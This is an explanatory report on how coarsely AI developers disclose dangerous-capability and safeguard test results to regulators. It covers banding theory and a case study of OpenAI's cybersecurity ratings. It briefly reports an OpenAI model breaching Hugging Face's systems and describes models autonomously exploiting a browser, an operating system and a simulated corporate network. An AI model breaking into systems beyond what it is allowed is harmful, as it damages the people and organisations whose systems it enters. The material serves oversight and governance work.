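# How coarse AI safety disclosures can be while still informing regulators

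## Safety tests, scores and bands: what developers report

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer network or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. They also test the safeguards meant to prevent people from misusing those abilities. Most of these tests produce numbers, but companies often announce their conclusion as a single word, such as "High", or as a statement that the model stayed below some threshold. A government that wants to know whether a model needs stronger protection may receive the numbers, the conclusion or neither. What it receives affects what officials can find out and what companies have reason to build.

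### From a test to a label

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, lists the main kinds in biology. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme. In a red-teaming exercise, experts act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. An uplift study compares people who work with the model against people who work without it. A common benchmark in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on such exercises in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

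Developers publish some of these results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes the tests, some of the scores and the company's view of the risks. These documents go by different names. Google's, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), has one set of chapters on what the model could help a malicious user do and another on how well its safeguards resist attempts to bypass them.

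Turning a score into a label takes a good deal of judgement. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses a request. They give it the best available tools to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. An internal committee reads the scores in a Capabilities Report. It can then decide whether the model has reached that level or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies and trials by outside experts.

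A test score, high or low, therefore does not by itself decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The committee also weighs how sound the tests were, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do. The threshold is defined in words, for example that the model gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological threat, and the tests only approximate it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, points out that the framework does not discuss the tests in detail. Readers have to look for those details in the system cards, because the label alone does not show how the company arrived at it.

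A band is a range of scores that share one label, and a cutoff is the score at which one band ends and the next begins. A capability threshold is a cutoff, set by a developer or by law, above which a model needs stronger safeguards. Disclosure is coarse when the developer reports results in a few bands, and fine when it uses many bands or reports exact scores.

### One model, five reports

In an invented example, a developer tests a model called Heron on forty hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. Heron solves twenty exercises on every attempt, fails twelve on every attempt, and solves each of the other eight on six of its ten attempts. That makes 248 successes in 400 attempts, or 62%. The developer set its capability threshold at 80%.

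| Form of disclosure | What the reader receives | What the reader can no longer tell |
|---|---|---|
| Every test run | 400 attempts, each with its exercise and outcome | Nothing that the test measured |
| Average with its error | 62%, with a standard error of 7 points | Which exercises Heron solved, and how reliably |
| One of five bands | "60 to 80%" | Whether Heron is near the bottom of the band or just short of the threshold |
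| Pass-fail (one cutoff, two labels) | "Below the threshold" | Whether Heron solved most of the exercises or none |
| Nothing | No report | Whether the developer ran the test at all |

The standard error measures how much the average would typically differ from its long-run value if the developer drew forty new exercises of the same kind. It is large here because Heron either completes an exercise or makes no progress on it, so a slightly different set could have changed the average considerably.

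A reader can work out each row from the row above it, but not from the row below. Even the step from the first row to the second loses information. Another model that solves each of the forty exercises six or seven times in ten could average the same 62% but pose a different hazard, because a patient attacker could use it against all forty targets, including the twelve that Heron never cracks. At the bottom of the table, where the developer reports nothing, an official should interpret the silence according to whether the law requires disclosure. Where it does not, silence may mean a bad result, an expensive test that nobody ran, or a company that saw no benefit in publishing.

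### Developer, certifier, regulator

Three parties have a stake in which row of the table applies. The developer wants to sell its model, keep pace with rivals and avoid delay. Crossing a threshold, or coming close to one, can slow its work and use up computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an example. One of the company's models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another looked as if it might have reached the top cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also estimated that its new monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The breach and the threshold finding came close together, so the threshold finding alone does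 not account for these effects.

A certifier measures quality and decides how finely to report it. In AI, the developer often does this job itself, which is one reason to be careful with comparisons to school exams or restaurant inspections. But there are also outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, which examined one of Anthropic's risk assessments with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reporting only that the risk was "low" would have left out that doubt. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material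 mattered to its findings. A certifier wants readers to believe it and developers to keep giving it access, and these aims can conflict.

The regulator wants to prevent serious harm without holding back models that are safe enough. How much detail it needs depends on its powers. A regulator that can only allow or block a release needs to know whether a model falls above or below a single threshold. More detail is useful if the regulator can also order further tests, set a date for the next inspection or scale the safeguards to the danger.

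### Hazard scores and safeguard scores

Heron's 62% is a hazard score, which measures a dangerous ability, and for regulatory purposes the developer wants it to be low. A safeguard score measures protection, such as the share of harmful requests that the finished product refuses, so the developer wants it to be high. OpenAI covers abilities in a Capabilities Report and protections in a Safeguards Report. The hazard result comes first because it determines how much protection the company must show.

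Much of what makes a model dangerous also makes it useful to customers. A model that finds security holes, for example, can help the people who patch them. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the model to buyers as Google's strongest and lists "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" as a selling point. Google's safety policy lists help with cyber attacks as a severe risk. An ability that brings in revenue can thus also create duties for the developer once it passes a certain level.

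A developer benefits from a hazard score below the cutoff, where it avoids extra requirements. It also wants its model to have as much ability as it can sell, so its preferred score is just below the cutoff. With a safeguard score, the developer benefits from being above the cutoff but has only a weak incentive to keep raising the score, because buyers may value some protection but also dislike a product that refuses harmless requests. Much of the economics of grading deals with qualities that buyers and graders both want to be high, and its lessons apply fairly directly to safeguard scores. For hazard scores, one has to check in each case whether the developer has an incentive to raise or lower the score, and how strong that incentive is.

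### The bands in use

Anthropic published the first company frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies and finds capability thresholds in nine. Most of the policies define these thresholds in words, though xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical benchmarks.

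OpenAI's safety policy sets two thresholds for each type of risk. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented new route. In cybersecurity, a model that automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish is High. One that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, with no human help, is Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025 because they played no part in its operations, which left everything below High in a single band. The Critical label went unused until September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied it to GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)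 had reported in August that the company was rewriting the policy, as models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

Anthropic used to have numbered AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined as sets of technical and operational measures. The number therefore described the protections and not the model. For example, a model that reached certain capability thresholds had to move up to the level 3 standards. A rewrite in February 2026 built the policy around periodic Risk Reports instead, and the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the levels only as notes in an appendix. Anthropic still uses bands, but now labels them with adjectives. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that the company had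 moved one of its ratings from "very low" to "low".

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), at version 3.1 since April, calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". Each is the minimum set of abilities that a model would need to cause severe harm by some foreseeable path. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level. It does not repeat the full assessment for every model update, so it wants the alert to come before any version can cross the critical level between assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff assess how near it is to the critical level and draw up a response. If they judge the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, the response may include updating the alert threshold. The April version also introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant but less than severe harm. These cover chemical, biological, radiological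 and nuclear weapons and the risk of a model escaping human control, but not cybersecurity.

Other companies use finer bands. According to METR, Microsoft rates abilities as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons of mass destruction, a model is "medium" if it gives a doctoral-level expert some help with a known threat, and "high" if it gives the same expert real help with a novel one. In all these schemes, the company that builds the model also sets the thresholds, and the California and European Union rules that METR quotes call for developers to define their own thresholds or tiers.

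### Why developers report coarsely

The most serious argument for coarse reporting is that detail can help people who want to cause harm. A full account of the steps in making a pathogen that a model handles well would be useful to someone who wanted to make one. The Frontier Model Forum therefore sorts information about biological tests into three tiers. The public gets general methods, limitations and headline findings, including overall risk levels such as "medium" or "high". Trusted networks, which can include government agencies, also get detailed methods and analysis. Developers share specific weaknesses only with the few others who need to act on them, at least until they are fixed.

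Under this scheme, reports tend to be coarser when the results are more worrying. If a model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond the overall level of risk. The brief also cites experts who want more openness than usual when researchers claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because such a result gives an attacker little to work with and outsiders need the details to check it.

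Developers also withhold detail to protect trade secrets. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its published results to protect intellectual property as well as safety, and the Forum's brief treats training data and proprietary test sets as private. A good private test takes a lot of work to write, and it becomes much less useful if the questions leak and later models learn the answers in training.

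Detailed reporting also takes staff time, both to write and to read. OpenAI releases models more often than it once did and relies on automated tests to keep up, with occasional slower studies to check them. All of this has to be documented for outsiders. The Anthropic report that SC Media described is 186 pages long. A label is much quicker to read, and it can be tied to a next step. When OpenAI cut its scale to two thresholds, it said that each one would map to "specific operational commitments".

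The danger of misuse and the worry about competitors are reasons not to publish scores, but they are much weaker reasons to withhold them from an agency that can keep a report confidential. Expense is also a concern when reporting to a regulator, though less than it might seem, because a developer that has already run the tests and computed a score spends almost nothing extra to include it with the label. Adding a label makes a report easier to read, but that is a poor reason to remove the score.

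How much the missing detail matters depends on what a regulator can still learn about a model from its band, given noisy tests and a limited set of possible regulatory responses. It depends just as much on how the developer behaves, since the developer knows the cutoffs before it decides what to build, which tests to run and which results to submit.

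## How much information bands remove when developers do not react

Suppose for now that developers do not react to the cutoffs, so the reporting rule does not change any model's score. A regulator that only wants a good estimate of the score then loses little information when scores are reported in a handful of bands, unless the top band is open-ended. A regulator that has to choose an action may lose nothing or quite a lot, depending on where the cutoffs are.

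### Guessing the score from the band

If every hazard score from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the scale is divided into k equal bands, an official who sees only the band label does best to guess the middle of the band. The usual measure of the error is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the guess and the true score.

When scores are spread evenly across a band of width w, their squared distance from the midpoint averages w²/12. Each of the k bands has width 1/k, so guessing the midpoint gives a mean squared error of 1/(12k²). An official with no report would guess one half every time, as with a single band (k = 1), and the error would be 1/12, the variance of the scores. Reporting k bands therefore leaves 1/k² of the variance unexplained and explains the other 1 − 1/k², which is 75% with two bands, 89% with three, 94% with four and 96% with five.

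The invented model Heron averaged 62 on a scale of 0 to 100. On that scale, a typical guess at a model's score is off by 29 points with no report, 14 points with two bands and 6 points with five. Heron's average had a standard error of 7 points, so reporting it in five bands would add less uncertainty than the test already had.

Real scores are rarely spread so evenly. Cox (1957) studied how to sort measurements into a few groups while losing as little information as possible, and gave recommendations for the normal distribution, or bell curve. With the best cutoffs for that distribution, two groups keep about 64% of the variance, three 81%, four 88% and five 92%. These percentages follow from the errors that Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes (2018) computed for the bell curve and several other distributions in *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate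 Distributions*. The table gives the share of variance that the best bands keep.

| Distribution of scores | 2 bands | 3 bands | 4 bands | 5 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all scores equally likely) | 75% | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| Normal (bell curve) | 64% | 81% | 88% | 92% |
| Exponential | 65% | 82% | 89% | 93% |
| Pareto-type, with some very large values | 46% | 66% | 76% | 83% |
| Student's t (3 degrees of freedom), with very large values on both sides | 41% | 59% | 69% | 76% |

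For the bell curve, the best five groups hold about 11%, 24%, 30%, 24% and 11% of the cases. Many researchers use groups of equal size instead. *Categorisation of continuous risk factors in epidemiological publications*, a survey of medical research, calls this simple and objective but statistically less efficient. The difference is small, since five equal groups would keep about 90% of the information.

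Extreme values are a bigger problem. In the Pareto-type case, the best division into five bands puts 75% of cases in the lowest band and only about one in 3,800 in the highest. A regulator that sees a few dozen models a year would probably never use the top band. By this measure, that band is worth having only because one extreme case can add so much to the variance.

### The open-ended top band

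The top band of a hazard scale usually has no upper limit. OpenAI's Critical label, for example, covers everything beyond its threshold. Percentage scores stop at 100 even though the harm a model could cause has no such limit. A model that solves every exercise in a test may be slightly or vastly more capable than the test can measure, so even an exact score of 100% is in effect an open-ended band.

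The Pareto distribution is a standard way to describe quantities for which a few cases are much larger than the rest. Among cases above a cutoff c, the chance that severity exceeds x is (c/x)^α, so a smaller exponent α means extreme cases are more common. The average severity in the band is the integral of x times its density, αc^α/x^(α+1), from c upwards. This equals α/(α−1) times the cutoff, as long as α is greater than 1.

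With α = 3, the average severity in the top band is 1.5 times the cutoff, compared with 3 times at α = 1.5 and 11 times at α = 1.1. At α = 1 or below, the average is infinite. The variance is infinite at α = 2 or below, so a table of percentages like the one above has no meaning for these heavier tails.

An official who pictures a typical case could easily underestimate the danger. At α = 1.1, half the cases in the band are less than 1.9 times as severe as the cutoff, but the 8% that exceed ten times the cutoff account for 79% of the total harm. Raising the cutoff does not help, because the average severity is still 11 times the new cutoff. Adding another band that starts at ten times the old cutoff separates out the worst 8%, but that band is also open-ended, and its average severity is 110 times the old cutoff.

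The regulator also needs to know α, but the labels provide almost no information about it. Ten reports marked "Critical" are compatible with any exponent, while ten severity estimates would allow a rough guess. Expected harm is nearly four times as high at α = 1.1 as at α = 1.5. Collecting severity estimates could also settle the open question of whether harm from AI models follows a Pareto curve at all. Even adding a rough order of magnitude to the top label would help a lot.

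### From estimates to decisions

A regulator eventually has to turn a score into one of a few actions, but that may not be a good reason to report only the categories that matter for those actions. Cancer researchers face a similar choice when they measure a tumour marker, a substance that helps to predict the course of the disease. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide to publishing such work, says that clinical decisions require categories but statistical analysis does not, and that the most information is lost when there are only two categories.

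In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare reports by the decisions they support. One report is at least as informative as a second if someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps using a random device, without learning anything more about the model. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their aims, can do at least as well with the first report as with the second. One direction is easy to see. An official who knows that Heron scored 62% can work out the label "60 to 80%" and do whatever they would have done with the label alone, so the exact score cannot make their decision worse.

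This result applies when a single decision-maker understands the report and can read it without effort or expense, and when nobody else changes their behaviour in response. It also leaves many pairs of reports unranked. If one scheme has cutoffs at 33 and 67 and another has them at 40 and 70, nobody can work out either set of labels from the other, so which scheme is better depends on the decision.

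Suppose that all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely and that a regulator has three possible actions. If it allows release without conditions, the expected harm equals the model's score, s. If it requires extra safeguards, the harm falls by half but the safeguards create other losses of 20, for a total loss of 20 + s/2. If it blocks the release, there is no harm but the public loses benefits worth 55. The total loss is smallest with unconditional release below a score of 40, with safeguards between 40 and 70, and with blocking above 70. The scores 40 and 70 are the regulator's action points, where its best action changes.

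Without a report, the regulator would require safeguards for every model, at an average cost of 45. With exact scores, it could reduce the average cost to 38.75, so exact scores are worth 6.25. The last column of the next table gives the share of this value that each set of bands keeps.

| Cutoffs | Variance kept | Scores that lead to the wrong action | Decision value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 40 to 70 | 80% |
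| 33 and 67 | 89% | 33 to 40, and 67 to 70 | 98% |
| 40 and 70 | 88% | None | 100% |
| 20, 40, 60 and 80 | 96% | 60 to 70, or 70 to 80 | 96% |

With cutoffs at 40 and 70, the regulator loses nothing by seeing only the label, because it takes the same action it would take if it knew the exact score. With cutoffs at 33 and 67, it requires safeguards that are not worth their cost for models that score between 33 and 40, and it blocks models that score between 67 and 70 for which safeguards would have been enough.

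Five equal bands give a better estimate of the score than any of the three-band schemes, but the regulator makes worse decisions with them. This is because the average score in the band from 60 to 80 is exactly 70, which gives the regulator no reason to prefer safeguards to blocking. Whichever it chooses is wrong for half the models in that band. More bands are certain to help only if they keep all the old cutoffs.

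In this example, slightly misplaced cutoffs cause only small losses because two actions are almost equally good near an action point. The loss grows with the square of the cutoff's distance from that point, so a cutoff that is 20 points off causes four times the loss of one that is 10 points off, as long as the regulator still takes the same action on each label. But this depends on harm rising smoothly with the score. If a model becomes far more dangerous once it can complete the last step of an attack, a cutoff that is wrong by only a few points could cause a very large loss.

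### When the action points are uncertain

Cutoffs at 40 and 70 give a perfect result only if whoever designs the report knows the regulator's action points in advance. Those points depend on costs, which change. Suppose the cost of safeguards falls from 20 to 15. Safeguards are then the best choice for any score between 30 and 80. A regulator that still receives the old labels will keep allowing models between 30 and 40 without safeguards and blocking models between 70 and 80, so it will make the wrong decision for one model in five.

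The regulator can ask for new cutoffs in future reports, but that won't reclassify the models it has already assessed. Its staff can quickly sort those models again if they have the scores, but if they have only labels, they have to ask the developers for the scores or repeat the tests. Most of OpenAI's thresholds were about three years old when the company began rewriting them, and a regulator's action points could go out of date just as quickly.

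Several agencies may also use the same report. An agency that protects power stations may want to act at a lower hacking score than one that buys software for schools. If three agencies each have two action points and none coincide, a single set of bands needs six cutoffs, and so seven bands, to serve all three without loss. *Coarse Information Design* (Lyu, Suen and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a research report, which needs different summaries for the head of engineering and the chief executive.

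They also analyse a buyer who chooses what to learn about a product before knowing the full cost of buying it, and so doesn't yet know how valuable the product must be to justify the purchase. A regulator is in the same position if it has to fix the reporting rule before it knows what safeguards will cost. If its action point could turn out to be anywhere on the scale, every band groups together scores that might call for different decisions, and no finite number of bands is as good as the exact score.

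### Where to put a fixed number of cutoffs

A law may still allow only a few labels, or readmay not cope with more. Lyu and colleagues worked out where to put the cutoffs in that case. In the simplest version of their model, more information always helps and the decision depends only on the expected score. The best scheme then has a property they call "dual expectations". Each label stands for the average score of the AI models that receive it. Each cutoff is a weighted average of the possible action points between the averages of two neighbouring labels, with more weight on points that are more likely or have more at stake.

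To put this more exactly, let u(x) be the regulator's expected payoff when it acts on an expected score of x. The second derivative, u″(x), measures how sharply the payoff curve bends at x, and hence how valuable information is there. If two neighbouring labels have averages x₁ and x₂, the cutoff between them is

s = ∫ t u″(t) dt ÷ ∫ u″(t) dt,

where both integrals run from x₁ to x₂.

A regulator who sees the lower label picks the action that is best for x₁. The payoff from that action, plotted against the true score, is a straight line that touches the curve u at x₁. The higher label leads to a different action, whose payoff line touches u at x₂. The cutoff belongs where the two lines cross, because both actions give the same payoff there. With any other cutoff, some models would get the less suitable action.

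If all scores are equally likely and the regulator's action point is equally likely to be at any score, the rule produces bands of equal width. With two labels, the cutoff is at 50. If the likelihood of the action point instead rises in proportion to the score, so that 80 is twice as likely as 40, the cutoff moves up to about 58 and the label averages are 29 and 79. If the regulator knows that its action points are 40 and 70, the rule puts the cutoffs exactly there.

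Lyu and colleagues also show where on the scale the bands should be narrowest. If the scores and the weights each have a single peak and tails that fall off at least as fast as an exponential curve, there is one narrowest band, and the bands get wider on either side of it. These conditions exclude the Pareto case. If most models score near 70 but decisions are most sensitive near 30, the narrowest band will probably lie between the two.

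Under the same conditions, the best cutoffs all rise when high scores become more common. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, changes its fuel-economy bands every year as the mix of vehicles changes. Doing the same for hazard scores would be questionable. If the cutoffs rise as models' scores rise, next year's model could get a lower label than this year's model with the same score, although it is no less dangerous. A regulator that knows the scores at which it would act should keep the cutoffs there, however many models pass them.

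### One label for several risks

Developers often test for several risks, and a reader may want one overall label. On a single scale, sensible bands are always intervals, so the only choice is where to put the cutoffs. When a cybersecurity score is plotted against a biology score, each label covers a region of the plot, and some region shapes discard information unnecessarily.

In *Bins*, Whitmeyer (2026) looks for "undominated" summaries. A summary is undominated if no other summary with the same limit on labels is at least as good for every decision and better for some. When the underlying information varies continuously, the undominated summaries are exactly those that use all the available labels and can be built by repeated straight cuts. The designer first divides the whole map by comparing weighted sums of the scores, and may then divide each region again using different weights. The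 resulting regions are convex, so if two models get the same label, any model on the straight line between them gets it too.

The paper is about beliefs over several possible situations, but it can be extended to a map of risk scores if the loss from each action changes in proportion to each score. Under that condition, the common practice of labelling a model "High" if either of its scores exceeds 70 is wasteful. A model with 75 in cybersecurity and 5 in biology is High, and so is one with 5 and 75. A model halfway between them, with 40 on both, is not, so the High region is not convex.

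A designer could improve this label without applying it to more models. If scores are evenly spread, the designer can remove the High label from some of the lopsided models and give it to the same number of models that score 65 on both risks. This raises the average score on each risk among High models and lowers it among the rest, so the label separates the two groups better.

A regulator that must act as soon as either score exceeds 70 would be right to object to this change. Its losses jump at 70 rather than changing in proportion to the scores, so "High on either risk" is exactly the label it needs. With two scores, as with one, the best labels depend on what the regulator has to do. Separate labels for each risk avoid much of this difficulty. With one cutoff per risk, they divide the map into four rectangles. Straight cuts can produce this arrangement, and no other four-label summary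 dominates it.

Whitmeyer also shows that an extra label always allows some improvement, and that an undominated summary cannot be improved without one. The best summary for a single known decision is simpler. It has one region for each action that the labels can lead to, and a single round of straight cuts produces all the regions.

### How people read coarse grades

All these calculations assume that officials interpret labels correctly. Pu, Abel and Carpenter (2026), in *Grade Inflation and the Interpretation of Labor Market Signals*, tested how people respond to coarser grades. They gave a maths test to 200 students and recent graduates and selected 18 as job candidates. They recruited 926 people online to act as hiring managers and randomly assigned them to one of three grading schemes. One scheme had nine grades, from C− to A+. The other two had three each, B− to B+ and A− to A+. The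 researchers told the managers that each grade covered roughly the same number of candidates, so the two three-grade schemes carried the same information.

Each manager saw the grade and gender of nine candidates, estimated their test scores and then set their wages. The researchers paid larger bonuses to managers whose wages came closer to the candidates' maths scores on the SAT, a US university admission test. The managers knew that the correlation between the two tests was only 0.54. They had said beforehand how well they expected men and women to do.

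With nine grades, managers put 92% of the weight on the test score they inferred from the grade and almost ignored their earlier expectations. That weight fell to 57% with the three B grades and 73% with the three A grades. In the researchers' model of a careful manager, it should have been about 25% under every scheme. The managers relied too much on grades throughout, and they responded to the change in detail much more strongly than the model would justify.

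The average error in wages rose only from 22% of the average wage to about 23.5%. That fits the earlier calculations, in which a few bands keep most of the information. But some candidates did much worse than the average suggests. Compared with nine grades, the B grades lowered wages for the best third of candidates by 39 SAT points, and the A grades lowered them by 18. Wages for the weakest third rose by 51 and 63 points, respectively.

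Managers' prejudices also affected wages more when grades were coarse. Among the quarter of managers whose expectations most favoured men, the gender gap in wages was small and statistically insignificant with nine grades, but reached about 45 SAT points with the three A grades. Managers who expected women to do better favoured women in the same way. An official told only that a model is "below the threshold" may likewise rely on the developer's reputation, which would help trusted companies and hurt unfamiliar ones regardless of what their models can do.

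The wording of the labels mattered too. Managers placed the cutoffs for the A and B schemes at almost the same test scores, yet they estimated that candidates with A grades had scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher. Labels also affect British house prices, which jump at the edges of energy-rating bands. Whether a company calls its middle band "low" or "medium" could therefore influence officials even if they know exactly where the cutoffs are.

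The comparison with regulators has limits. About half of the managers had taken part in hiring at work, but none got feedback during the experiment. Officials who see the same labels every year and later find out how the models behaved might get better at interpreting the labels.

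## What regulators miss between one cutoff and the next

Regulators need to know how fast scores are rising across successive models as well as where the latest model stands. Labels are poor evidence of that speed because they stay the same while models improve within a band and change only when one crosses a cutoff. OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings from August 2025 to December 2026 are a good test case because the company and outside testers published many of the scores behind them.

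### OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings

OpenAI reported that capture-the-flag results rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, but the label did not change because both models were below High.

In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI explained why it did not rate the model High. It had studied past cyber attacks that caused severe harm and found that each one took three skills: discovering advanced exploits (ways to break in through a software flaw), running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid discovery. OpenAI tests each skill separately, and strong results on all three tests are necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. In the capture-the-flag test, a model gets credit for an exercise if it succeeds at least once in twelve attempts. In Cyber Range, which uses simulated networks,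 GPT-5 failed all four scenarios for which it has a result, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed those four and two of four new ones. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made too many mistakes on CVE-Bench, which measures how reliably a model can break into web applications on a single attempt.

The scores rose steeply that autumn, but someone who saw only the labels would have thought little had changed. The system card identified consistency as the main thing still missing. It also included evidence against the rise from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, which found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better at hacking than GPT-5. The newer model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one.

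One likely reason for the disagreement is compaction, which lets a model continue a long task after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. OpenAI let the model use up to ten windows, but Irregular did not have time to use compaction fully. An official who saw both results could have asked how easily an attacker might do what OpenAI's testers did.

In February 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a different label from its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, although their scores were nearly the same. The new model did no better on the capture-the-flag exercises, and it scored 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gain amounted to about three of 102 attempts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the new model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI had criticized the older model's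 consistency, so those few attempts may account for the new label.

As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman described it more simply as "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone relying on the post or the label could have concluded that hacking ability jumped in February, even though most of the rise in these tests had come with earlier models.

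High remained OpenAI's top cybersecurity rating for the next six months. SiliconANGLE noted that it covered GPT-5.6 Sol and a few earlier models. During that time, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured large changes in performance. On its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, gentic.news reported. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April.

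On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

The scores released with Astra showed how much had changed, though some of the evidence was mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test on 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems. Astra broke into ten of them and Sol into one. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without guidance. It wrote a working exploit for the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version they had tested lacked some of the usual protections, and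 Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. Its exploit for the operating system took less than 12 hours.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* was more reserved. It reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. The largest gain was on challenges Irregular had classed as easy, where the success rate rose from 14% to 63%. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical calls for exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so an outsider could reasonably have asked whether one browser and one operating system were enough.

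### Zero Energy

AISI published stronger evidence for the rating on 1 December. Its hardest test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with good security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These results show that the step from High to Critical reflected a large difference between Sol and Astra. They are hazard scores, though, and don't show what a member of the public could do with the released product, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

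OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, so neither the label nor the success rate shows that the newer model is faster and cheaper. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that a typical success took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. An attacker with a fixed budget could attempt about two and a half times as many break-ins with the newer model.

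Exact scores are of little use when a test is far too hard for one model and too easy for the next. Sol scored zero on Zero Energy and its successor scored 100%, so readers learned no more from the success rate than they would have from a pass-fail label. AISI had spent five months building the Zero Energy network and expected it to last much longer as a test.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's label | Results from OpenAI and outside testers |
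|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High | 27% on capture-the-flag exercises |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | 76% on capture-the-flag exercises; no gain in Irregular's tests |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | 90% on CVE-Bench, up from 87% for its predecessor |
| Until August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 34 of Irregular's 226 challenges; never solved Zero Energy |
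| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges; solved Zero Energy for $429 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Solved Zero Energy for $168 |

Over these sixteen months, someone reading only the labels would have learned of two changes, one in February and one in September, with a hint of the second in August. The scores also showed the rise in autumn 2025, the small step in February and the fall in the price of an attack under the Critical label. But some scores came late. AISI did not report Sol's failure on Zero Energy until three months after OpenAI released Sol's successor.

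### How much warning an alert cutoff gives

The simplest way to get earlier notice from labels is to add an alert cutoff below the capability threshold. The faster scores grow, the less notice this gives.

Suppose a hazard score doubles every T months and the danger level is D. A developer sets an alert cutoff at a fraction f of that level, so the alert comes when the score reaches f × D. After another t months the score will have grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). It reaches D when that factor equals 1/f, so the warning time is

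t = T · log₂(1/f).

If scores double every four months, an alert set at half the danger level gives the regulator four months' warning. An alert at a quarter of the danger level gives eight months, and one at 80% gives less than six weeks.

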